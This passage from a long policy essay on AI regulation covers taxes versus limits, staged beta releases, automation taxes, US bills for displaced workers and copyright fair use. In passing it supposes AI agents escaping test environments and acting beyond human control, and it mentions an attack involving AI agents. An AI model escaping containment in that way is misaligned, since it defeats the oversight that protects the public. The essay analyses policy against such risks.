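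The hybrid lets a company pay to exceed the limit. That makes sense for smoke, but not for AI development when exceeding the limit even slightly would be catastrophic.

### Which would companies choose?

The factory's owners would prefer a standard. In the full-information example, cutting 5 tons costs them $25 under either instrument, but under the tax they also pay $150 for the 15 tons they still emit. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1975 that this helps to explain why governments so often use direct controls when most economists prefer taxes. As Yohe summarises their argument in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, regulated companies prefer quantity controls and have the means to press politicians for them. Controls can raise profits, because prices go up when a whole industry has to produce less, much as they do in a cartel.

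Main and Baird (1976), in a comment also called *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, found a mistake in another part of the analysis, about two consumers who face equal quotas, but the point about who pays does not depend on that part. Fullerton (2001), in *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, showed that a government can design eight kinds of policy, including taxes, regulations and legal liability, to be equally efficient, though they differ in who gains and who loses.

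If AI companies say they would accept mandatory testing but not a tax, that is weak evidence about which would protect the public better, because they would have reason to say so even if the two worked equally well.

### Steady harms and thresholds

Some AI harms grow roughly in proportion to use. Twice as many phishing emails probably do about twice the damage, so the benefit of stopping one more email is nearly constant. Under Weitzman's rule, a tax works best in this situation.

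A tax on AI use would mostly fall on uses other than fraud. Suppose a million tokens' worth of phishing does $1,000 of damage, and one token in 10,000 goes to phishing. The average damage across all use is then 10 cents per million tokens. A tax at that rate would barely affect a fraudster, while a tax of $1,000 per million tokens would end ordinary use. Fines for fraud and rules about account checks or refusals target fraud more directly.

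Lost income may also rise fairly steadily with use. But it is mostly not an externality, so a corrective tax would have little external cost to match. Actual AI tax bills therefore need another justification, such as raising revenue.

Other harms have a threshold. Small improvements to a model do little damage until it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. An agent may be harmless until a slight improvement lets it escape from its test environment and do irreversible damage. Weitzman's extreme example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplane flights. Offering a price for flights would get them from the cheapest suppliers, but it is safer to order the planes because the result would be a disaster if too few turned up.

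This argument for limits is weaker when nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and could begin at any of 100 steps in capability, all equally likely. Before anyone starts, each step adds $1 billion of expected damage. The expected marginal damage is flat, and Weitzman's rule favours a tax of $1 billion a step. A limit has the advantage only if regulators have some idea where the danger begins. (His straight-line approximation also fits badly near a cliff, so for catastrophes the formula is a guide to direction and not to size.)

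Such a tax would still need a way to count the steps. Weitzman mentioned open-pit mines, where it is nearly impossible to record how much pollution seeps into the ground but fairly easy to check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. AI risk looks similar, because a regulator can check whether a developer tested a model for dangerous capabilities much more easily than it can measure the expected damage in dollars.

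### When developers and regulators disagree about risk

Even if a regulator could put a dollar figure on the risk, the developer might not believe it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this disagreement. In the model, a single developer has made an AI system and can release it over two periods. The developer charges a price that captures all the value users get from the system. Each user imposes an unknown amount of harm on everyone else, and the developer expects less harm than the rest of society does.

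The developer can first release the system to a limited number of people in a beta test. A bigger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but the testers' use does harm in the meantime. After the test, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

In an invented example with the same structure, a system has 1,000 possible users and is worth $10 to each of them per period. It is either safe or does $40 of harm per user to others and none to the developer. The regulator thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, so it expects $20 of harm per user and would not release the system to everyone yet. The developer puts the chance that the system is harmful at only 10%. Testing it on 500 people would certainly show whether it is harmful, and testing it on 125 would have a 50% chance of showing this. Given the regulator's beliefs, the best number of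 testers is 125.

A tax can make the developer pay for the harm that actually happens. Guerreiro and colleagues proved that such a tax works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. In this example they disagree. The developer expects to pay $4 per user and earn $10, so it releases the system to all 1,000 people at once.

The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, equal to the harm it expects. Each test user then costs the developer $20 in tax and brings in $10. The developer still runs a test because it wants the chance to sell to everyone later. But it is too confident that the test will go well, so it tests on 405 people instead of 125.

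Raising the tax to $28 would bring this developer down to 125 testers. A developer that shared the regulator's view would choose 125 testers at a tax of only $20, and at $28 it would test on about 39 people. To set the right rate, the regulator has to know what each developer believes. It cannot rely on asking, because developers could pay less by pretending to be more worried than they are.

Guerreiro and colleagues' solution has two stages:

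1. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release straight away. Otherwise it limits the number of people in the beta test.
2. The regulator looks at the results. It approves full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone, and orders the developer to withdraw the system if they do not.

In the example, the regulator limits the test to 125 people. Every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants to test on 125 or more, so they all test on exactly 125, whatever their private beliefs. If the test reveals nothing, the regulator still expects more harm than benefit and orders withdrawal.

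| Policy | Users in the first period | Expected gain to society over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1,000 | −$20,000 |
| Developer pays for actual harm | 1,000 | −$5,000 |
| Tax equal to the harm the regulator expects | 405 | $450 |
| Two-stage rule | 125 | $1,250 |

Disagreement undermines the tax only in the first period, before the test results are known. In the second period, the regulator has the results and can set the tax at zero for a safe system, or at the system's full price for a harmful one so that the developer withdraws it. The tax fails in the first period because it cannot get every type of developer to run a test of the right size.

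Even that failure applies only to ordinary taxes, which charge a fixed rate per user. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that is zero if a developer chooses the right number of users and confiscatory otherwise. It works as well as the two-stage rule, but it is in effect a limit on the number of users.

A more serious reservation is that the figures in the table use the regulator's beliefs, as Guerreiro and colleagues do when they judge welfare. If the developer's 10% is the right probability, releasing to everyone at once and withdrawing the system if it proves harmful would gain $15,000, while the two-stage rule would gain only $5,250. The rule deals with over-optimistic developers by relying on the regulator's estimate, which might be too pessimistic. The regulator also has to know what the system is worth to users and how much a test of a given size is likely to reveal.

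The economist Joshua Gans favours acting after harm occurs more strongly. He found that liability and other instruments that respond to actual harm do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that making developers pay for harm works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagree with them little and can pay. The last condition is hard to meet. In the example, a developer that could never owe more than its revenue would release the system at once, even if it fully shared the regulator's fears, because it would keep $10 per user if the system were safe and lose nothing if it were not.

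The two-stage rule suits misuse that grows with the number of users, such as fraud. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar in April 2026, when it gave only limited access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about risks to society. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, before that release, people often found it implausible that firms would restrict access for this purpose.

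It suits loss of control less well. The model assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, so a test on an eighth of the population does an eighth of the damage, but one escaped agent could do a great deal of harm with no users. If a release is irreversible, the rule also loses its beta test and its second stage, because the regulator couldn't withdraw a system that the test showed to be harmful. The regulator then allows the systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbids the rest.

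### Taxing some uses more than others

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, are more favourable to taxes. They modelled an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, everyone becomes more confident that there won't be one.

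The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector using the technology cannot stop using it. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Adoption is slower at the higher growth rate because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong.

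Left alone, companies adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology can correct this completely if the rate varies by sector. The right rate is the expected damage that the company ignores, or in their notation:

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive in that case. η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. δ is the damage to society and γ is the part of it that the company bears, both per unit of the technology's quality, Q. ρ is the discount rate, and g is the technology's growth rate.

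The tax is zero in the safest sector, about 21% of output in a sector where annual damage would be twice output, and about 99% where it would be five times output, so no single rate comes close to suiting all three. These rates use the figures for the slower technology in the paper's example and assume, as one of its graphs does, that the company bears the square root of the damage.

A uniform tax delays adoption everywhere, but whatever the rate, the companies that bear the least damage themselves still adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. If the platforms have the least to lose, they will adopt first under any uniform tax. A uniform tax can produce the best outcome only if the sectors that do the most damage to society also bear the most damage themselves.

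When sector-by-sector taxes are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, which they call a regulatory sandbox. The ban can change which sectors adopt the technology first, and a uniform tax can change how quickly they adopt it, so using both is generally better than using either alone.

Taxes do better in Acemoglu and Lensman's model than in Guerreiro and colleagues' model mainly because everyone shares the same beliefs about the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology, so no one has to decide how large a test to run. That assumption seems reasonable for harms that researchers can study from outside, but less so for harms that show up only in use.

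Both models are about adoption or release. A lab that is still experimenting with a dangerous system has not adopted it in any sector or sold it to anyone, so neither tax would apply.

### Can a tax restrain loss of control?

Brian Slesinsky once proposed a small tax on API calls, the requests that other software sends to an AI model, to discourage people from letting models run in loops without supervision. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was current, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that such a tax would do very little in the cases that matter most. A company that runs its own model does not buy API calls. An AI system that has escaped human control will not pay the tax, and a tax office works far too slowly to stop it. Some countries might also refuse to collect the tax and attract the business.

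Mowshowitz thought the tax could even make things worse. If every call costs extra, customers will want to get more out of each call, which gives developers a reason to train the most powerful model they can.

The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the first objection, because a tax on API sales would not have covered OpenAI's own agents.

The best reply to the objection that a tax cannot catch a rogue AI is that a tax, like a safety standard, has to work on the developer beforehand, and the government can identify and charge a developer. A tax on computing power would reach internal experiments as well as sales. Mowshowitz preferred a tax on training runs, at a rate that rises steeply with the model's size and the computing power and data used to train it. Large training runs are easier to find than individual uses, and the government could collect the tax before the model does anything.

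This reply works for the amount of risky development, but it does little for the amount of care developers take. Two developers that use the same computing power would pay the same tax, even if one ran its agents in a leaky test environment. The government could offer a discount for good containment, but it would then have to define good containment and inspect for it, which is most of the work of writing a standard.

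Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, found another weakness in taxes on development. In their model, a developer learns privately about a technology's dangers as it works, and the regulator does not know what the developer will learn or how fast. They looked for the policy with the best result in the worst case. Under a tax that rises in proportion to research, the worst case is one where the only possible news is bad news and none has arrived yet. Each month without bad news makes the developer just optimistic enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same information would stop, and the resulting losses have no upper limit. They think this pattern is natural for harms that are "lumpy and extreme", such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology.

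Their best policy combines a fixed fee with a hard limit on how far development may go. The developer pays the fee at the start, so the fee does not affect later decisions, and a developer that gets bad news has every reason to stop. If no bad news comes, the developer must still stop at the limit. Mowshowitz's steeply rising tax would come close to this policy if the rate became prohibitive at the right point.

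Koh and Sanguanmoo would let the regulator change the limit as evidence about safety comes in, but only in response to what the regulator itself has learned. An agency without the expertise to learn anything would have to leave it unchanged, however safe the technology turned out to be.

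## Which instruments fit income lost to AI?

Call centres are an obvious place to look for jobs lost to AI, because chatbots can answer many of the same questions. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarter-end counts going back to 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. According to Revelio, call centres had long been one of the most reliable routes into formal office work in middle- and lower-income countries.

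The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. Call centres may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Revelio also works largely from public sources such as online career profiles, which people often update late.

The Philippines, where much of this work is done, seems to be an exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, though entry-level jobs are a concern. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes an investment firm's chief economist who thinks AI is fuelling the industry's growth. Both trends could be real if the total amount of work is shrinking while more of it moves to cheaper countries.

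*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported in October that AI had not yet displaced US workers on a large scale and that most AI-related job cuts were in technology. So far, this evidence supports insurance against large losses more than a programme sized to the losses already visible.

### Three targets

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote in The American Prospect that Congress should tax AI "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program". Other supporters of AI taxes want to replace the payroll tax revenue that governments lose when people stop earning wages. A tax that suits one of these three goals can be useless for another.

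Suppose a company pays a clerk $50,000 a year, then replaces the clerk with an AI service that does the same work for $20,000. The clerk finds another job that pays $35,000. Supporting the household means making up some of the lost $15,000. The US government also loses $2,295 a year in Social Security and Medicare payroll taxes, which take 15.3% of most wages, counting the employer's half. If the clerk never works again, that loss is $7,650 a year. Slowing displacement means giving the company a reason to keep the clerk.

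The tax would have to exceed 150% to make the clerk cheaper than the AI service. At 3%, the service costs the company $20,600, which is still $29,400 less than the clerk. For the earlier $500 brochure that a chatbot now writes for $20, the tax would have to exceed 2,400% to make the human writer cheaper.

Setting a tax too high also reduces the revenue it raises. Suppose that without a tax, Americans would spend $200 billion a year on AI services and AI would displace 1 million workers. Suppose also that each percentage point of tax cuts AI spending by $4 billion and that job losses fall in proportion.

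| Tax rate | AI spending | Revenue | Workers displaced | Revenue per displaced worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $188 billion | $5.6 billion | 940,000 | $6,000 |
| 10% | $160 billion | $16 billion | 800,000 | $20,000 |
| 25% | $100 billion | $25 billion | 500,000 | $50,000 |
| 40% | $40 billion | $16 billion | 200,000 | $80,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Tax revenue peaks at a rate of 25%. A 40% tax prevents four-fifths of the job losses but raises no more than a 10% tax. The lower revenue matters less because fewer people need help, and the money available for each of them keeps rising with the tax rate.

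But job losses probably wouldn't fall in proportion to spending. Buyers give up the uses that save them least, and replacing a clerk saves a lot. If all 1 million jobs are lost anyway, the 25% tax provides $25,000 for each displaced worker and the 40% tax only $16,000. The higher tax would then discourage a lot of harmless AI use and leave the government with less money for the people it meant to protect.

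### Should legal rules redistribute income?

Instead of taxing AI, a government could forbid the company from replacing the clerk. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994) makes the standard argument against using legal rules this way.

Kaplow and Shavell pointed out that a legal rule that takes more from high earners discourages work just as an income tax does, and also distorts the activity it governs, which an income tax does not. A government can therefore replace a rule that favours the poor with an efficient rule, adjust the income tax to make up for it, and leave everyone better off.

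In the example, suppose the owner of the company earns $300,000 while employing the clerk, and the AI service costs $20,000 to run.

| | Owner | Clerk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law forbids the switch | $300,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| The company switches, with no transfer | $330,000 | $35,000 | $365,000 |
| The company switches, the owner pays $20,000 in tax and the clerk receives $19,000 | $310,000 | $54,000 | $364,000 |

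The missing $1,000 pays for administration. Both people are better off with the tax and transfer than with the law. The law costs the owner $30,000 and the tax costs $20,000, so the tax should also discourage the owner less from building up the business.

But the transfer may never happen. Kaplow and Shavell compared what a government could do, without considering how likely it is to do it. If Congress allows the switch but doesn't pass the tax, the clerk ends up with $35,000 and would have been better off under the inefficient law.

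An income tax also treats the clerk the same as anyone else who earns $35,000. This is a serious problem if the aim is to compensate those who lost out, but hardly one if it is to help people on low incomes. A special payment for displaced workers would fix this, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and the payment might make the clerk slower to take the new job.

Other scholars have questioned the argument's assumptions. Christine Jolls argued in 1998 that people may react less to a legal rule than to a tax of the same expected size, for instance because they underestimate the chance that the rule will affect them. Chris Sanchirico argued in 2000 that the argument depends on people differing only in their ability to earn, and that legal rules can be useful when people differ in other ways.

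Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles give a reply that is closer to AI in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). They found that a tax on robots can be worthwhile as long as the workforce includes people who are too settled in routine jobs to retrain. The tax props up their wages, which an income tax cannot do for a single occupation. Once those workers have retired, the best tax on robots is zero.

Kaplow and Shavell's argument is about rules meant to redistribute income, so it does not count against a tax that corrects a real external cost. Lost income is usually not such a cost, but some economists think large-scale automation would impose one.

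### The case for a corrective automation tax

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) summarises Falk and Tsoukalas's argument that AI layoffs reduce demand for every company's products. Each company saves on its own wage bill but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

Suppose ten companies sell everything the clerk buys. The clerk finds no new job and spends $35,000 a year less, so each company loses $3,500 in sales. Assume for simplicity that all of this is lost profit. The clerk's employer saves $30,000 on wages and comes out $26,500 ahead, while the other nine lose $31,500 between them. Together, the ten companies are $5,000 worse off. If every employer does the same, they all end up poorer, and none of them can prevent it by keeping its own clerk. A corrective tax of $31,500 on the switch would make the employer take the other nine companies' losses into account.

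Unemployment benefit would restore some of the clerk's spending, but each employer would still have the same reason to automate. This is why the argument leads to a tax on automation, not just more generous benefits.

The argument is weakest in how it treats the money the company saves. The owner has another $30,000 and the AI supplier has taken in $20,000. If they spend it all with the same ten companies, total sales don't fall. Demand drops only if the people who gain from AI spend a smaller share of their income than the people who lose, and if government spending or lower interest rates don't make up the difference. The effect also depends on how quickly the clerk finds work. The externality could therefore be large if layoffs come suddenly and close to zero if they come gradually.

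If a government wanted to slow layoffs, it could use a more targeted measure than a tax on all AI use. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists several taxes on employers, including a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. These apply when an employer replaces a worker but not when it chooses not to hire one, a choice that may hurt entry-level workers most. A layoff tax can even discourage hiring, because an employer would owe the tax if it later laid off the new employee.

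A milder option is to stop subsidising automation. Casar's office says companies currently get a tax break when they automate a job, because the US tax code taxes capital more lightly than labour. South Korea's so-called robot tax changed a tax credit for investment in automation, and Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that this may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

### Replacing lost tax revenue

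About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, cited by Ramzanali. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, the government can collect less even while the economy grows.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI use, give Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP:

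(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, taxes on labour can raise at most 46% of GDP. This maximum falls to 26% if capital receives 70% of income, and to under 10% if it receives 90%. Governments stay well below the maximum, but they lose room to raise rates as it falls.

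Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the first, workers receive much less of the economy's income, but people still do nearly all the consuming. They favour taxing consumption at this stage, because people pay the tax when they spend, whether their money came from wages or shares. In the second stage, AI systems replace human labour completely and use many of the resources themselves. The government then has to decide how much of the AI capital to take. They also consider taxes on capital, economic rents, computing power and tokens.

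A drawback of a consumption tax is that workers who lose income to AI pay it too. Someone who has to spend all of a reduced salary pays tax on all of it, while a rich person can save part of their income and defer the tax on that part. A government that relied on a consumption tax would therefore need to return some of the money to poorer households.

Irwin and colleagues propose a narrower version, a token tax. It is a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, a customer's $1 worth of tokens would bring the government 10 cents. The cloud company that runs the model would check how many tokens the AI company had sold, in up to three stages:

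1. The cloud company compares the reported number of tokens with its own records of use.
2. If that fails, it applies a standard rate based on average use.
3. If that fails too, it inspects the model's workings directly.

Irwin and colleagues call for research on a token tax and acknowledge unsolved problems, especially how to handle companies that run models on their own machines. They judge, without measuring it, that the tax poses a lower risk to innovation than six other taxes, including corporation tax and a tax on computing operations.

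The proposed token tax would apply only to final consumption, so a person who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday would pay it, and a business that uses one to serve its customers would not. Exempting businesses avoids distorting production, but the exemption also covers companies that replace clerks with AI. The tax might therefore raise revenue, but it would do almost nothing to slow job displacement.

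Irwin and colleagues also want poorer countries to benefit. They would collect the tax where people use the tokens, so that countries without AI companies get some of the money. This would help countries that buy AI services, but not those that lose export work to AI. If an American bank replaced a call centre in Manila with a chatbot for its American customers, any token tax would go to the United States.

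### Which harms suit a tax?

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to share out costs and gains, and to pay for regulators. They argue that what a government taxes has to match the particular harm.

They use the example of data centres, which can push up electricity prices for people nearby, partly because power companies have to build for demand that may never arrive. Taxing electricity use gives operators a reason to use less power, and taxing reserved capacity encourages them to make their demand more predictable. Ohio has tackled unpredictable demand without a tax, by making large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

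Faivre and Cen consider taxes that would replace payroll revenue lost when AI displaces work. They also discuss taxing AI companies to support creative workers, though copyright has traditionally governed payments to authors.

They think that privacy loss and discrimination may be poor candidates for taxation because these harms involve people's rights. That seems right, since a landlord who pays a tax on each biased rejection has still discriminated, and the money does not give the rejected tenant a home. It would also be odd for a government to base a tax on an efficient level of discrimination.

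Their third reason matters for loss of control. A tax on AI use does little to make developers more careful, but it could pay for inspectors who make them more careful. The tax rate would then depend on the inspection agency's budget rather than on an estimate of the damage.

Taxes also have a political advantage in the United States. Most bills may need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but the Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. This gives lawmakers a reason to use a tax even where another instrument would fit better.

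### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several taxes and benefits in 2026. None of the four main proposals had become law by early December.

| Sponsor | Where the money comes from | Where it goes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | A tax on AI companies that rises with unemployment | Grants to create jobs | Introduced in the House on 6 August |
| Kelly | Taxes on AI and digital advertising | A trust fund for workers | Introduced in the Senate on 24 September |
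| Wyden | A separate tax on data-centre operators | Longer unemployment benefits and retraining | Draft text released on 23 October |
| Sanders | A one-time 50% tax, payable in shares | A public wealth fund | Introduced in the Senate in June |

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, as described in Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), is meant to use tech profits to address job losses. It would tax the largest technology companies to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. An advertising tax affects automation even less than a token tax does, so this proposal is about supporting households.

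Senator Ron Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would do the most for someone who has just lost a job. States would have to pay benefits for at least 26 weeks and replace at least 75% of a worker's wages. They could cap the weekly benefit, but at no less than two-thirds of the state's average wage. In a state where the average is $1,200 a week, the clerk would get about $721 a week, or $18,750 over 26 weeks. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, according to Blake, and workers displaced by technology could get up to 26 more weeks while retraining. A separate allowance would cover gig workers.

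The benefits stop when the clerk takes the $35,000 job, but the loss of $15,000 a year continues. Wage insurance would pay part of the difference between the clerk's old wage and the lower new one. At 50%, the clerk would receive $7,500 a year. The United States has used a version of it for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* estimates the cost of a plan to protect workers from disruption by AI.

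Existing unemployment insurance has problems that longer benefits won't solve. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that claims in 2026 did not rise with unemployment, which suggests that many people who lose their jobs never receive benefits. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for supporting people who lose a job "for any reason". That is simpler than asking an official to decide whether a clerk lost a job because of AI, a recession or poor management, and the household needs the money whatever the cause.

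Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is designed more to share the gains from AI than to compensate people who lose income to it. The government would take half of the largest AI companies' stock and could pay Americans a yearly dividend. If the fund held $1 trillion of shares and paid out 4% a year, each of 340 million people would get about $118. The same money would give 1 million displaced workers $40,000 each. A one-time tax should not change how much companies automate if they believe it won't be repeated, but they may not believe that. The government would also profit from the growth of companies it regulates, because it would own half their stock.

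Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but the plans that lawmakers and aides described to Reuters in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) were mainly about electricity costs, independent testing and liability. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

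### How much would Casar's tax raise?

According to a summary by PRIA, a bill-tracking service, Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would charge large AI companies the higher of 2% of the market value of the tokens they process and 3% of their revenue from AI services, including some dealings with related companies. Both rates would rise once unemployment passes 5%.

For a company that sells all its tokens at market value, the 3% calculation always gives the higher figure. The 2% calculation gives a higher figure only if the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue, which could happen if the company gives many of them away.

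If the covered companies had $200 billion a year in AI revenue, the tax would raise $6 billion a year at 3%. If AI had displaced 1 million workers, that would be $6,000 each, less than a third of what the clerk would get from 26 weeks of Wyden's benefits.

Casar's bill would spend the money on jobs rather than cash payments. The jobs would be in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure, and would come with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. If each job cost $60,000 a year, $6 billion would pay for 100,000 of them, one for every ten displaced workers. Jobs for all 1 million would cost $60 billion. Raising that much would take a tax rate of 30% even if the tax did not reduce AI sales. If sales fell as quickly as in the earlier table, no rate would raise more than $25 billion.

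These figures are for the starting rate, and Casar expects the tax to grow. In response to economists who would rather tax profits, he said in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that AI use will rise along with unemployment, while corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI.

A percentage tax on AI services works only if AI stays expensive. A 3% tax on the $20,000 service that replaced the clerk raises $600. If competition cuts the price to $2,000, the tax raises $60, though the clerk has lost just as much. Most of the gain from cheap AI goes to the company that uses it. If that company keeps its original saving of $30,000 as profit, the 21% corporate tax collects $6,300. If it passes the saving on to customers, a general consumption tax collects some of the money when they spend it.

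Corporate tax also has gaps. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, and that five large technology companies that supply or distribute AI received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

The unemployment trigger is also imprecise. It uses U-4, which counts the unemployed and people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work for them. U-4 would go up in a recession that had nothing to do with AI, and it would not count the clerk who took a job for $15,000 less.

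### Objections to taxing AI

AI use is hard to define. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind a search engine counts, since the results can later become training data for a model. Tokens are not a standard unit, because two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and one model can produce different counts when the sentence is translated. Casar's higher-of-two rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

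Casar's rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to enforce. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) explains that the company deploying such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A company could claim that it installed the model to improve its service and that the layoffs were a coincidence, and a tax inspector would have to prove otherwise.

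The company that pays a tax to the government may not bear its cost. AI companies can raise their prices, and their customers include freelancers and small businesses as well as large employers. If the companies pass on the whole tax, the former clerk pays it too when using a chatbot in the new job. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports his comment that the tax was not in his economic interest. However, Anthropic's customers might end up paying much of it.

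Relocation is a bigger problem for taxes on data centres than for taxes on sales. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy cites Tax Foundation researchers who warn that ending tax breaks for American data centres may drive investment overseas. A tax on sales to American customers applies wherever the computers are. But an American bank could avoid it by hiring a foreign call centre that buys its AI abroad.

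The last objection is that the tax would make the country poorer. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution argue that a tax specifically on AI would slow adoption without raising enough money to deal with the national debt. They would rather reform capital taxation in general. In the example, stopping the switch costs society $15,000 a year, because the clerk could earn $35,000 elsewhere while the AI did the old job.

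That figure depends on the clerk finding work. If the clerk never works again, the switch saves the owner $30,000 and costs the clerk $50,000, so total income falls by $20,000. Total income breaks even if the clerk's new job pays $20,000, the same as the AI service costs to run. Irwin and colleagues warn of another "Engel's Pause", the period from about 1790 to 1830 when British wages stagnated while output per worker grew rapidly. If AI displaces people faster than they can find decent work, a temporary tax to slow adoption could be worth the lost productivity. But for a call-centre worker who quickly finds another office job at lower pay, wage insurance would help more than a tax on chatbots.

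## Can copyright protect the incomes of creative workers?

Many writers, artists and musicians want AI companies to pay them directly, whatever Congress does about taxes. Developers trained their models on these people's work, usually without asking, and the models now compete with them. Copyright is the obvious law to use because it already lets creators charge for copies of what they make. But the lawsuits so far have been about the use of books and other works, and charging for that use is different from insuring a writer against losing work.

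### What copyright protects

Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive rights for a limited time, including the rights to copy and distribute it. It covers expression, meaning the particular words, images or sounds, but not facts, ideas or style. A novelist can stop someone from printing copies of her romance about a duke and a governess, but can't stop a rival from writing another novel with the same premise.

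Copyright ordinarily does not protect creative workers from losing customers to a competitor who copied nothing. In Harvard Magazine's *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet gives the example of record players, which put restaurant musicians out of work without infringing anyone's rights.

AI companies still have a copyright problem, because training a model involves making digital copies of the works it learns from. Their main defence in the United States is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

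1. The purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose.
2. The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than computer code.
3. How much of the work the defendant copied.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work.

The defendant has to prove fair use. A defendant who fails will often pay for a licence and keep using the work, so a win for authors would not necessarily take any AI model off the market.

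### Market dilution

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California disagreed about the fourth factor within two days of each other.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by three authors, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use. He rejected the objection that AI models would produce a flood of competing books, saying that teaching schoolchildren to write well could also cause "an explosion of competing works". In his view, the Copyright Act is not concerned with that sort of competition.

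Vince Chhabria was hearing a similar case, in which thirteen authors had sued Meta over its Llama models. Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, called Alsup's comparison "inapt", because one person with an AI model can turn out countless books in a tiny fraction of the time a human writer needs. His own argument, now known as market dilution, goes roughly like this:

1. Copyright exists to give people a reason to create.
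2. If a kind of copying would substantially shrink the market for the originals once it became common, it weakens that reason. This makes market harm the most important fair-use factor.
3. A developer copies books to train a model, and the model's users can then produce endless books on the same topics or in the same genres.
4. Those books take sales from the originals or bury them in online shops, even though none of them is a copy.
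5. The original copying has therefore harmed the market, and the harm can outweigh a highly transformative purpose.

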